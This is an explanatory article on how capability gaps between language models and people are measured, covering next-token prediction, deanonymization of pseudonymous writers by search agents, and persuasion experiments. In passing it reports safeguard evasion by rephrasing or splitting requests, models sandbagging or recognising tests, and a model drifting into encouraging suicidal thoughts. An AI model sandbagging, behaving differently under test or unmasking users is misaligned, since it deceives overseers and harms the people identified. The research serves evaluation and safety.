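# Capability gaps between language models and people, and the risk of misplaced reassurance

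## What a capability gap is and what it takes to show one

A capability gap is a difference between what an artificial intelligence (AI) model and a stated group of people achieve on the same task under stated conditions. Either the model or the people may do better. Researchers measure these gaps for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly to learn what work the programs could take over and what harm they could help someone do. Most people form their view of these programs by using them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. Users usually encounter a courteous assistant that declines some requests and occasionally gets something simple wrong.

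That experience gives a model a harmless appearance, meaning an impression of safety that comes from its tone, refusals, visible mistakes or uneventful use. People can easily conclude from this that the model is weak or safe. When the evidence does not support that inference, the belief is misplaced reassurance. People also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with more than it can do for them, often because of a high test score.

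### Manner, willingness and ability

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called parameters that together turn an input text into a prediction. The model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. As Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026), during pre-training the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, while the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. To write something, the trained model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any text it receives in the voice that text suggests.

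Language models learn to behave like assistants in post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this works at the AI developer Anthropic. Developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", let the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjust the parameters to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful lines more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. Much of the training signal comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is trained towards answers that the second model scores highly. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and some developers add separate filters to block harmful inputs or outputs. These refusals and filters are the model's safeguards. They limit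 what a released model will do without removing the underlying ability. Marks and colleagues think a user is in effect talking with a character in a story that the model writes, but they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

Manner, willingness and ability are easy to confuse. Manner is the tone in which a model answers, willingness is whether the released model carries out a given request, and ability is what the model can do when someone draws out its best performance. In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, summarised by Türkoğlu, raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, post-trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. They had reason to, since the post-training also roughly halved the rate at which models added invented information to summaries and answers, from 41 to 21 per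 cent. Zheng and colleagues separated manner from ability more cleanly. Training a model on selected conversations raised its marks for conversation but hardly changed its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Post-training can also make a model much more capable, because developers now reward models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. During such training, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. A model may therefore become both more courteous and more capable during post-training, and people cannot tell from its courtesy how much more capable it has become.

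A definition of capability has to allow for occasional failures and lucky guesses. *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts Harding and Sharadin's 2024 definition, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Requiring reliability excludes isolated successes. Specifying appropriate conditions allows for a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong. Success must also not be a coincidence, which excludes a model that has memorised the answers. On this definition, a refusal counts as not trying, so it gives no evidence about capability either way.

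### The four parts of a gap, and three ways to measure it

A claim about a capability gap can't be checked unless it specifies the task, the comparison group, the conditions and the measure. Claims omit these details often enough that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities. Among other things, they criticize reports in which developers state that a model scored above the "human average" without identifying the people it was compared with.

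The task is the exact set of questions or jobs, with a rule for what counts as success. The comparison group is the people researchers compare the model with, who could be crowd workers (people who do small paid jobs online), trained specialists or the best in the world. A model can beat crowd workers and still do worse than specialists on the same test. The conditions for people are the time, tools, instructions and pay they get. The conditions for the model cover elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, time and computing power that testers use to get its best performance.

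*Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, describes its conditions in enough detail for a reader to judge them. People and models attempted the same 79 problems. The people had about four and a half hours, earned $340, and could use programming, algebra software and internet search, but not AI. The models got one attempt at each problem, and only the final answer counted. The paper also reports that its sessions with people were not fully uniform. The human score may well change with different pay or recruits. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on a set of visual puzzles, similarly notes that its average describes paid online workers at that rate of pay and is not a universal measure of human ability.

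Three measures are in common use. Here *X* is the score of a randomly drawn member of the comparison group, and *M* is the model's score.

- The difference in mean scores is the average of *M* minus the average of *X*. Researchers give it in points, or divide it by the standard deviation of the people's scores (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average) so as to compare gaps across tests.
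- The share of people the model beats is the probability that *X* falls below the model's average score. This is the model's percentile.
- The chance that the model beats a randomly drawn person is the probability that *M* exceeds *X*, with ties counting half.

If the model scored the same every time, its percentile would equal its chance of winning. But language models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) finds that tests often don't account for this variation. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line over many steps. For agents, developers also quote a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

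An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the four parts. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test. Specialists who spend ten minutes on the same test average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. The difference in means is 10 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the specialists' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the share of them below 60 is

Φ((60 − 50) / 15) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 0.75,

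where Φ(*z*) is the part of the curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from the average. The model is near the 75th percentile. "Better than the average specialist" would be a fair summary, and "better than specialists" would not. In a group of fifty, twelve or thirteen would outscore the model, and the top scorer would typically reach about 84.

That calculation depends on the specialists' scores following a bell curve. If half the specialists scored 35 and the other half 65, the average would still be 50 and the standard deviation still 15, but the model would beat exactly half of them. Variation in the model's own score also matters. If the specialists' scores follow the bell curve and the model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10, its chance of beating a randomly drawn specialist is Φ(10 / √(15² + 10²)), about 71 per cent.

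The gap reported for the same model can vary widely with the time each side gets and the people the model is compared with. If the specialists had a day instead of ten minutes, and their average rose to 75 with the same spread, a model still scoring 60 would trail by 15 points and beat about one specialist in six. If the model also had longer and reached 70, it would trail by 5 points and beat 37 per cent of them. Against crowd workers who average 35 in ten minutes, again with the same spread, the model's original score of 60 would beat about 95 per cent of people.

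Real comparisons also have small samples. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on maintaining industrial equipment, gave the same 40 questions to nine people and 29 models. The people averaged 45 per cent, with scores ranging from 25 to 67.5 per cent. Seven models scored above the best person, but with only 40 questions, a few lucky answers can change a score substantially. After a correction for the number of models, six beat the human average by more than chance would readily explain, and none beat the best person by that standard. The paper does not claim that the models match certified specialists.

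### How comparisons go wrong

Researchers learned much of what they know about faulty comparisons from tests of language understanding. By the early 2020s, AI systems had outscored people on several well-known tests, and some researchers called their performance superhuman. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU stands for natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from. Their main case was SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them, in one case by nearly eight points.

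On almost every task, the systems answered all the questions while people answered only a sample, which for one set of yes-or-no questions was 3 per cent of the total. People's pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks it was not published. On one task with unpublished pay, people got 18.2 per cent of simple true-or-false judgements wrong, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that pay might be the reason. This remains a guess because motivation is hard to reconstruct afterwards, though the original designers could have addressed the question at the time.

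Some of the answer keys were wrong. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the key accepted "mass of the object" and rejected "the object's mass". A sensible person could lose a point on that question, while a system that had learned the quirks of the data might gain one. Systems also did surprisingly well on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only one of the two sentences, because the crowd workers who wrote the items had used words that gave away the answer. Leaked items were a bigger problem. One system's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 76 per cent to below 2 per cent when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

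Declerck and colleagues concluded there was "no real evidence" of superhuman performance in language understanding. They added that nobody could claim the opposite either, because the right experiments did not exist. People who cite the paper as evidence that models were inferior to humans have misread it.

The verdict of 2023 can't be used to judge the models of 2026, because a good deal has changed since. The systems that scored above people in 2023 were specialised ones, with extra training for each task. In results collected by Declerck and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 58 per cent on a task about causes and effects on which people scored 100. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading general-purpose systems matched or exceeded expert-level performance on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, and some had solved problems from the International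 Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. As models improved, the comparison groups changed from crowd workers to people with doctorates. Some study designs have also improved. *Soohak* and *DiagnosticIQ* both give people and models identical questions.

Bengio and colleagues still list data contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, among the reasons test results give limited insight into real-world performance. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* adds a problem with scoring. When every answer is marked simply right or wrong, a near miss and a catastrophic blunder lower the score equally, so the average score can hide the very errors that would get an expert fired.

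The faults described so far mostly make a model look more capable than it is, but others make it look less capable. People in an experiment commonly get instructions, practice questions and attention checks, while testers often give the model only the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that could not answer in the format a test required, although the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers showed that it had the relevant competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares good results without competence to a student who cheats, and bad results despite competence to a knowledgeable student who does badly because of nerves. Experimental psychologists guard against both errors, but according to that paper, researchers studying language models have guarded almost exclusively against mistaking good results for competence.

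Weak elicitation is the most serious fault on this side, because it can hide an ability that matters for safety. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a reader who sees a low score in a report often cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability, the testers did not try hard enough, or safeguards blocked the answers. These explanations call for quite different responses.

A perfectly fair contest between people and machines may not be possible. Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined matches at games such as chess and Go and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists even there, where both sides follow the same rules. That seems right, so researchers have to rely largely on disclosing how they made the comparison. The standard of McCaslin and colleagues requires a report to describe who the people in the comparison were, how the researchers recruited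 them and got their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. With those facts, a reader can at least work out whether the comparison favors the people or the model.

### Should models sit tests made for people?

All of the faults above can be fixed in principle, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise an objection that better pay and cleaner answer keys would not resolve. They write that a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm may return a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They think the same problem arises when language models take intelligence tests, personality questionnaires and professional exams.

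Their argument rests on how designers build such tests. A designer starts from a theory of some trait that nobody can observe directly, writes questions that ought to reflect it, tries them on a sample of the intended population and keeps the ones that behave as the theory predicts. In the simplest model, the score on question *i* is

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ the strength with which the question reflects it, αᵢ a constant for the question and εᵢ noise. The sample fixes αᵢ and λᵢ for that population. Scores from another group mean the same thing only if the relation holds there too, so that two test-takers with equal ξ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. The technical name is measurement invariance. Researchers can test for it, and Sühr and colleagues argue that without such a test nobody may read a model's score as a measure of a human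 trait.

A researcher who compares only average scores on a personality questionnaire would wrongly find a human-like personality in a model that gives the same answer to every question. Designers phrase some questions so that agreement counts towards a trait and others so that it counts against it. The model therefore scores near the middle of the scale, as the average person does.

Exams are a harder case, since an exam question has a right answer whoever answers it. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons on human tests can reveal valuable things about what models can do, but they object to inferring a human quality from the score. A person who passes the bar exam can usually also check whether a court case exists, because the same years of study produced both skills. A model can have one skill without the other. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming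 sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The case illustrates the danger, but they offer no evidence that exam results misled these lawyers.

This objection does not defeat a claim about a capability gap if the claim states all four parts and is only about the task. Saying that a model outscored 75 per cent of specialists on these questions in ten minutes requires no theory of intelligence, but saying that it is as capable as a specialist, or predicting from the exam how it would perform on the job, does. The same reasoning applies to underrating a model, since failing a puzzle that a child can solve does not mean it has the general ability of a child, just as a high exam score does not make it a lawyer.

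Sühr and colleagues consider a defense of ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use, which they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Benchmarks often rank models in a stable order even when the exact scores shift between versions of a test, and that stability has helped the field progress. Sühr and colleagues accept this for models with the same training data. But people have not been trained on that data, so a model's lead over a human sample on one task may vanish on the next.

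### The model alone, the person alone, and the two together

A capability gap is the difference between how well a model does alone and how well a person does alone. For many purposes, how well a person does with the model's help matters more. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another group an ordinary alternative, such as internet search, and compare the results.

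The size of the gap does not determine the uplift, which also depends on how the person uses the model's answers. In the invented example, the specialist scores 50 alone and the model scores 60, a gap of 10 points. If she copies every answer the model gives, she scores 60 and gains 10 points. If she can tell when it is wrong and supplies her own answer there, the pair may reach 75. She may also reject its good answers and accept its bad ones, and score below 50.

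*Position* by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), which is not the paper on human tests with the same title, collects evidence that such divergences occur in practice. Bansal and colleagues found that making a system as accurate as possible on its own can make the team that uses it less effective, because people find it harder to predict where a complex system will fail. Chen and Chan studied creative work and found that non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when they worked from a draft the model had written. Woelfle and colleagues, however, reported teams of people and models that appraised medical evidence more accurately than either alone.

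Tests can mislead about safety in either direction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse, since a malicious user can choose the tasks, correct the errors and carry out the parts that the model cannot. But Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because real tasks are messier than test questions. Both can be true for different tasks and users, and only a study with human participants can settle which is true for a given task.

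### Inferences behind misplaced reassurance

Much of the ease people feel around language models comes from five observations: the model is polite, it refuses dangerous requests, it makes silly mistakes, it passed its tests, and nothing has happened so far. All five can be true of the same model, but concluding from any of them that the model is weak or safe requires a further premise, and any error is usually in that premise.

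Politeness would be good evidence of safety if a model kept its courteous character whatever the user did, and if courtesy went along with good conduct in other matters. The second condition has some support. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which training a model only to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm people, which suggests that a character's traits are linked in these models. The first condition is more doubtful. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far a model's internal activity moved away from the assistant character during a conversation. In one exchange between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress, the drift ended with the model encouraging suicidal thoughts. Holding the activity within a safe range reduced the effect, so the problem may be manageable. None of this evidence measures ability. A steady and well-meaning assistant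 can be extremely capable, and a person who asks it for help may intend harm.

A refusal shows that a safeguard worked once, on one wording. It shows that the model is safe only if the safeguard also holds against other wordings, against a request split into small, harmless-looking pieces, and in every copy of the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, harmful outputs have become harder to obtain, but rephrasing or splitting a request still sometimes works. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A refusal shows that the model can't do the task only if the model also fails with its safeguards off, and ordinary users never see that version. Developers can also mislead readers by reporting results from tests with safeguards on, which McCaslin and colleagues warn make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a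 way around them.

A model can fail at easy tasks and still do well at hard ones. Bengio and colleagues, writing on evidence up to December 2025, describe systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image. This unevenness, in which a model is better than experts at some tasks and worse than most people at others, is called jaggedness. Silly mistakes reassure people because human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so somebody who cannot count the cups in a photograph is unlikely to be an expert chemist. A model's mistake is evidence of a limit when it falls within the task of concern, it recurs under good elicitation, and neither a tool nor a human partner can fix it. An agent that regularly loses track of its task halfway through a long job may be unable to finish that job alone. Its past arithmetic errors are much weaker evidence of a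 limit, particularly if it now has a calculator.

"It passed its tests" can mean that a model showed a skill or that it showed no dangerous ability, and the two meanings mislead in opposite ways. A pass on a test of skill leads people to trust the model with the whole job, which is justified only if the test resembles the job, including the parts where a wrong answer does damage. A pass on a safety test leads people to think that the model lacks a dangerous ability. That conclusion requires strong elicitation, a test that covers the ability in question, and a model that behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The last condition has become harder to assume. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has grown more common, and models may also sandbag, or perform below their ability. How much a clean result should reassure people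 depends on how well the testers have dealt with these possibilities.

The absence of any disaster so far is evidence of safety, though usually weaker than it feels. If a model causes no harm in 1,000 independent uses, a standard statistical rule of thumb says that the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, or up to 3,000 harmful uses in a million. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm and that future uses will resemble past ones. Developers often replace their models and add tools, so a year without known harm from a chatbot that could only write text is weak evidence that a successor with a browser and a command line is safe.

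## Predicting the next word and inferring facts about the writer

By 2022 even small language models were better than people at predicting the next token of a text, though few users had reason to suspect it. A chat window shows the words a model picked but not the probabilities it assigned to the others, so users can read an ordinary-looking sentence without noticing a very large capability gap.

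Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured this gap early and clearly in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. In their first experiment, 60 people played a guessing game on a website. They were either staff and advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory where most of the work took place, or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. The site showed the start of a passage of web text, and the player named the token that seemed most likely to come next. The site then revealed the right token and asked for the one after it.

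The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent of them right. GPT-3 got 56 per cent on the same text. (*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the researchers' original blog post, gives GPT-3 49 per cent, which is still 20 points higher than the players.) GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, outscored every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people each spent roughly five hours guessing more than 500 tokens, and they scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

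Some of the gap may arise because people read whole words, and nobody had taught the players how the system splits words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only the tokens that were whole words, 62 per cent of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell why. Players may have been losing points on fragments, but the restriction also removes many rare proper names, which models predict well because they were trained on so much text. The 27-point difference therefore reflects both skill at prediction and familiarity with the format, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

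The comparison group is also open to question. One reader of the blog post pointed out that calling a Go program superhuman means it beats players who were the best of many and had trained for years. No such players exist for token prediction. Seven people with five hours' practice are weak evidence of what a champion could do, though their results show that people don't learn the skill quickly. Shlegeris and colleagues allow that some people might, with enough practice, beat models the size of GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat substantially larger ones. That seems fair, and models the size of those two were already small in 2022.

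### Measuring perplexity in people

A single best guess leaves out most of what a predictor does. Someone who gives the right word a 40 per cent chance and another word 45 per cent gets no credit in the guessing game, although the prediction was a good one. Developers train models on the full set of probabilities, and the usual measure of success there is perplexity:

*P* = 2^*L*, where *L* = −E[log₂ *h*(*y* | *c*)].

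Here *c* is the text so far, *y* is the token that came next, and *h*(*y* | *c*) is the probability the predictor gave it. *L* is the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 10 means the predictor was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Computing this for a model is easy. A person can't write down probabilities for the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked for something simpler, namely how likely one token is compared with another. Let *r*(*x*, *y* | *c*) be the number of times more likely the person finds *x* than the right token *y*. Because all the probabilities add up to 1,

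*h*(*y* | *c*) = 1 / Σₓ *r*(*x*, *y* | *c*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including *y* itself, whose ratio is 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text reads "She drank a cup of". The right word is "tea". The person judges "coffee" to be 0.5 times as likely as "tea", and "soup" 0.25 times as likely. The ratios add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the person has in effect given "tea" a probability of 1/1.75, or 57 per cent. The loss on that word is log₂ 1.75, or about 0.81 bits. Suppose the person then gives the right word in the next text a probability of only 1/8. The loss on that word is 3 bits, so the average loss is about 1.9 bits and the perplexity is about 3.7. A few badly misjudged words can therefore raise the perplexity a lot.

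Nobody can collect a ratio for every one of 50,000 tokens, so the researchers used GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, to generate about ten likely alternatives for each text. They divided each ratio by the probability of generating that alternative, so that common alternatives would not count too heavily. In each round, one of 54 participants read up to 120 tokens, saw the true next token and one of the alternatives, and clicked one of eleven probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent. The researchers pooled 1,640 comparisons, covering 120 places in texts, by assuming that everybody has the same probabilities in mind, an assumption they call dubious in their own blog post.

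A player who knows that one candidate came from a model can use that knowledge. If the player thinks the model writes exactly as people do, they should answer 50 per cent every time, and the researchers would learn nothing from the answers. The researchers therefore designed a scoring rule under which players did best by reporting their own ratio, but some players found the rule hard to understand.

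Estimated human perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small. Shlegeris and colleagues plot the human estimate but don't give the number in their text. They describe the differences between people and models as much larger than half a bit, which is a factor of about 1.4 in perplexity. Their method gives too low a figure for any predictor that differs a lot from GPT-2 small, so the true human perplexity could well be higher than the estimate. But the estimate also rises when people are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs. A player who clicks 1 per cent for the correct token has claimed that the alternative was 99 times as likely, but may have meant only "I doubt it".

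People still did worse when the researchers dropped a random half of the participants, and again when they kept only the 84 places where the right token was a whole word. The direction of the gap is therefore well supported, but its size is not. Other attempts to measure human perplexity also have problems. One much-cited presentation put people at about 12 and GPT-3 at 20.5, which would make people the better predictors. But the human figure came from ratings of how natural some sentences looked, converted to perplexity using a curve that its makers extended far beyond their data.

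### Reading times and the growth of the gap

Several readers of the blog post raised the deeper objection that people may predict language very well without being able to turn those predictions into clicks on a website, much as someone can catch a ball without being able to calculate where it will land. If so, the two games measured people's skill at the games rather than their ability to predict language.

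Reading times avoid this problem because people predict upcoming words without being asked to. Readers slow down at words they did not expect, and researchers can measure the slowing with an eye tracker or by having people press a key for each new word. A model that predicts as readers do should assign low probability to the same words. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, models that predicted text more accurately also matched human reading times more closely. From around 2022 the pattern reversed, and more accurate models matched reading times less closely. The newer models could predict words that readers still did not expect.

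Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas developers train models such as Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Models also retain far more of what they have read. Few readers can finish the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", and a regression analysis showed that models predict proper names of this kind much better than people do. Within a single text, a model can use thousands of earlier words without forgetting any. Unlike people, models predict a passage almost perfectly when it repeats.

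This evidence is indirect, since a reading time is not a prediction score and other things also slow readers down. Oh and Linzen call the data on the mismatch very partial and ask for new experiments with people. Still, the evidence makes it harder to attribute the 2022 result to clumsy clicking, and it suggests that the gap has grown since then. Oh and Linzen's explanation also fits the whole-word result, in which the gap shrank once most of the rare names were gone.

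### From better prediction to broader ability

GPT-2 predicted text better than people in the games but wrote noticeably worse than they did, which surprised people who heard about the result. This was an early reason to doubt that being superhuman at prediction, the task models learn from, makes them superhuman at language in general.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a text, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, down to details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. To use an example from Oh and Linzen, anyone can complete "I purchased a" with a sensible noun, but a good predictor also has to judge how much more likely "banana" is than "cassowary". In the first version of their paper, Shlegeris and colleagues added that much of next-token prediction consists of guessing sentence structure and word choice, which isn't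 useful in most applications. They dropped that passage from the revised version, but the point is still valid, because almost nobody needs to know which of two synonyms a stranger will use.

One reader of the blog post argued in the opposite direction, reasoning that brains and models both learn by prediction and that people were better than GPT-3 at mathematics and other tasks, so people must be better at the underlying prediction. Another replied that some parts of predicting language matter for people's lives, such as grasping what somebody is trying to communicate, and others don't, such as the exact choice and order of words. Perplexity may put a lot of weight on the parts that don't matter, so a model could have a much better average than any person and still be worse at what people care about. The reply is more convincing, because an average over all tokens cannot show which of them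 a model predicts well.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, examine what learning by prediction can and cannot deliver. They begin with the best argument in its favour. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole answer equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(*r*₁, *r*₂, …) = P(*r*₁) × P(*r*₂ | *r*₁) × P(*r*₃ | *r*₁, *r*₂) × …

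A perfect next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any pattern of text, including carefully planned solutions to problems. Sceptics usually answer that real predictors are imperfect and that their errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this objection misses the main difficulty, because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step has learned a good plan and only fails to carry it out. Such a model might still succeed if a procedure checked its answer and fixed the mistakes.

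They are more worried that training may not produce an accurate predictor in the first place. During training, the model receives the correct answer up to each point and predicts the next token, a method called teacher forcing. Their test case is a map in which several separate paths lead out from a central starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of all the connections, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Working backwards from the goal makes the task easy, because only one route leads from there to the start.

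Teacher forcing lets the model use a shortcut. Given the first correct step, it can find every later step by looking up which point connects to the previous one, without using the goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the shortcut removes most of the training signal that would have taught the model to do that. Bachmann and Nagarajan report that two kinds of network failed completely on new maps of the same type. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead avoided the failure in some settings.

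Average accuracy can be badly misleading here. In an invented example, a map has five paths of five steps each. A model that has learned only the shortcut guesses the first step and is right one time in five. It gets the other four steps right whenever it is given the correct path so far. Its next-token accuracy is (0.2 + 4)/5, or 84 per cent, but it finds the goal only 20 per cent of the time.

The map task shows that good prediction does not guarantee good planning. The task is artificial, though, and it does not show that large models cannot plan. Models now also learn from rewards for correct final answers, and they can write out intermediate steps before committing to an answer. Developers still build most of a model's other abilities on prediction training, but they have to measure separately how well that training has prepared a given model for a given job.

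### From word prediction to the identity of the writer

Inferring facts about a writer is related to predicting the next word, and it has obvious practical uses. A writer's age, home region and occupation all affect which word comes next, so a model that picks up cues about them will predict better. The same cues would help it answer a direct question about the writer. This is a plausible explanation for the ability, though the privacy research measures the ability without testing its origin.

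*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point for this research. Earlier privacy worries centred on memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data. Inference doesn't require those details to be in the training data. If a new post mentions a tram line, a school-leaving exam and a knee operation, a reader may be able to guess the writer's city and approximate age, although the writer stated neither.

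In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went beyond inferring writers' attributes and identified writers by name. Researchers have long known that a few harmless facts can identify a person. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87 per cent of Americans. But older software needed such facts in structured tables, and only a skilled investigator could extract them from years of rambling posts. Pseudonymous accounts were fairly safe in practice because few people were worth that effort.

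In one test, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 people, named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise almost always declined to guess. It therefore identified 67 per cent of the users (its recall), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right (its precision). On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25 to 52 per cent and precision from 72 to 90 per cent.

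These people had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say the profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A more realistic test used interviews in which scientists described how they use AI. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some identifying details. The agent worked on 33 of the 125 transcripts and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they had to check the matches by hand and cannot be sure of the true rate. In the other 22 cases, the agent refused or gave no name.

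Lermen and colleagues also tested whether models could match accounts in bulk. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, their system searched for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When it was set to give only its most confident matches, so that 99 per cent were correct, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older technique without language models found 0.1 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much people have written. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, with 90 per cent of matches correct, the system matched 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

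Every person in the LinkedIn test had a matching account to find, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that precision falls when few targets have a match. At 45.1 per cent recall and 99 per cent precision, the system names the wrong account for roughly one person in 220. If somebody ran it on 10,000 people of whom only 100 had an account in the pool, and wrong answers stayed equally common, it would produce about 45 real matches and 45 false ones. Those false matches could matter more to the people wrongly named than any of the system's correct matches.

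This does not show that models are better than people at the task, because the technique that found 0.1 per cent of the accounts was software, not a human investigator. Lermen and colleagues write that the agent does in minutes what "could take hours" for a dedicated investigator, but that is an estimate of time, not a comparison of scores. They agree with Staab and colleagues that models do not necessarily exceed human ability here, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. But the agent cost only $1 to $4 per profile, while an investigator who needed three hours would cost $120 at an assumed wage of $40 an hour. Anyone who relied on being too unimportant to investigate has therefore lost much of that protection, even if models are no better than investigators.

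### What the user of a chatbot sees

A friendly conversation gives the user almost no evidence of how well a model predicts the next word or how much it can infer about the writer. Superhuman prediction produces fluent sentences, which people can also write. Inference is even less visible, because a model can infer things without asking probing questions. Somebody who asks for help with a letter to a landlord may mention a lease, a baby and a night shift because the letter requires them. The assistant writes the letter and has no reason to remark on what those details suggest about the person's age or income. A user who takes this tact as a sign that the model could not work these things out is wrongly reassured.

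Lermen and colleagues instructed their agents to identify people and gave them the means to search, so their results do not show that a chatbot builds a profile of everyone who asks it about a lease, or that anyone keeps the inferences it could make. But a chatbot's wrong guess about a user's age would not show that an agent would fail to identify that user, because an agent that can search the web and check its candidates has far more information than a model answering from one short message.

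Most of the people at risk would not be in the conversation. Someone who wants to identify a writer supplies the text, which may be years old, and the writer gets no sign that anyone has asked, even if the model refuses.

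## Persuasion in text conversation

The target of a persuasive chatbot reads every word of the conversation but cannot see how well a human persuader would have done in the chatbot's place. Researchers measure this capability gap by assigning similar people to talk with either a model or a person, then comparing how much their opinions or actions change.

Comparisons published in 2025 gave mixed results. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people held short written debates with either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people when it had no information about its opponent. When it was given the opponent's age, gender, politics and a few other facts, the odds of the opponent agreeing with it more afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. The researchers first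 concluded that the personal facts had made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without those facts is no longer statistically significant.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a two-choice quiz. A chat partner, either a person or a language model, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker followed them. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for on 67.5 per cent of questions, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant lead over people overall, though it did better than they did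 at arguing for wrong answers.

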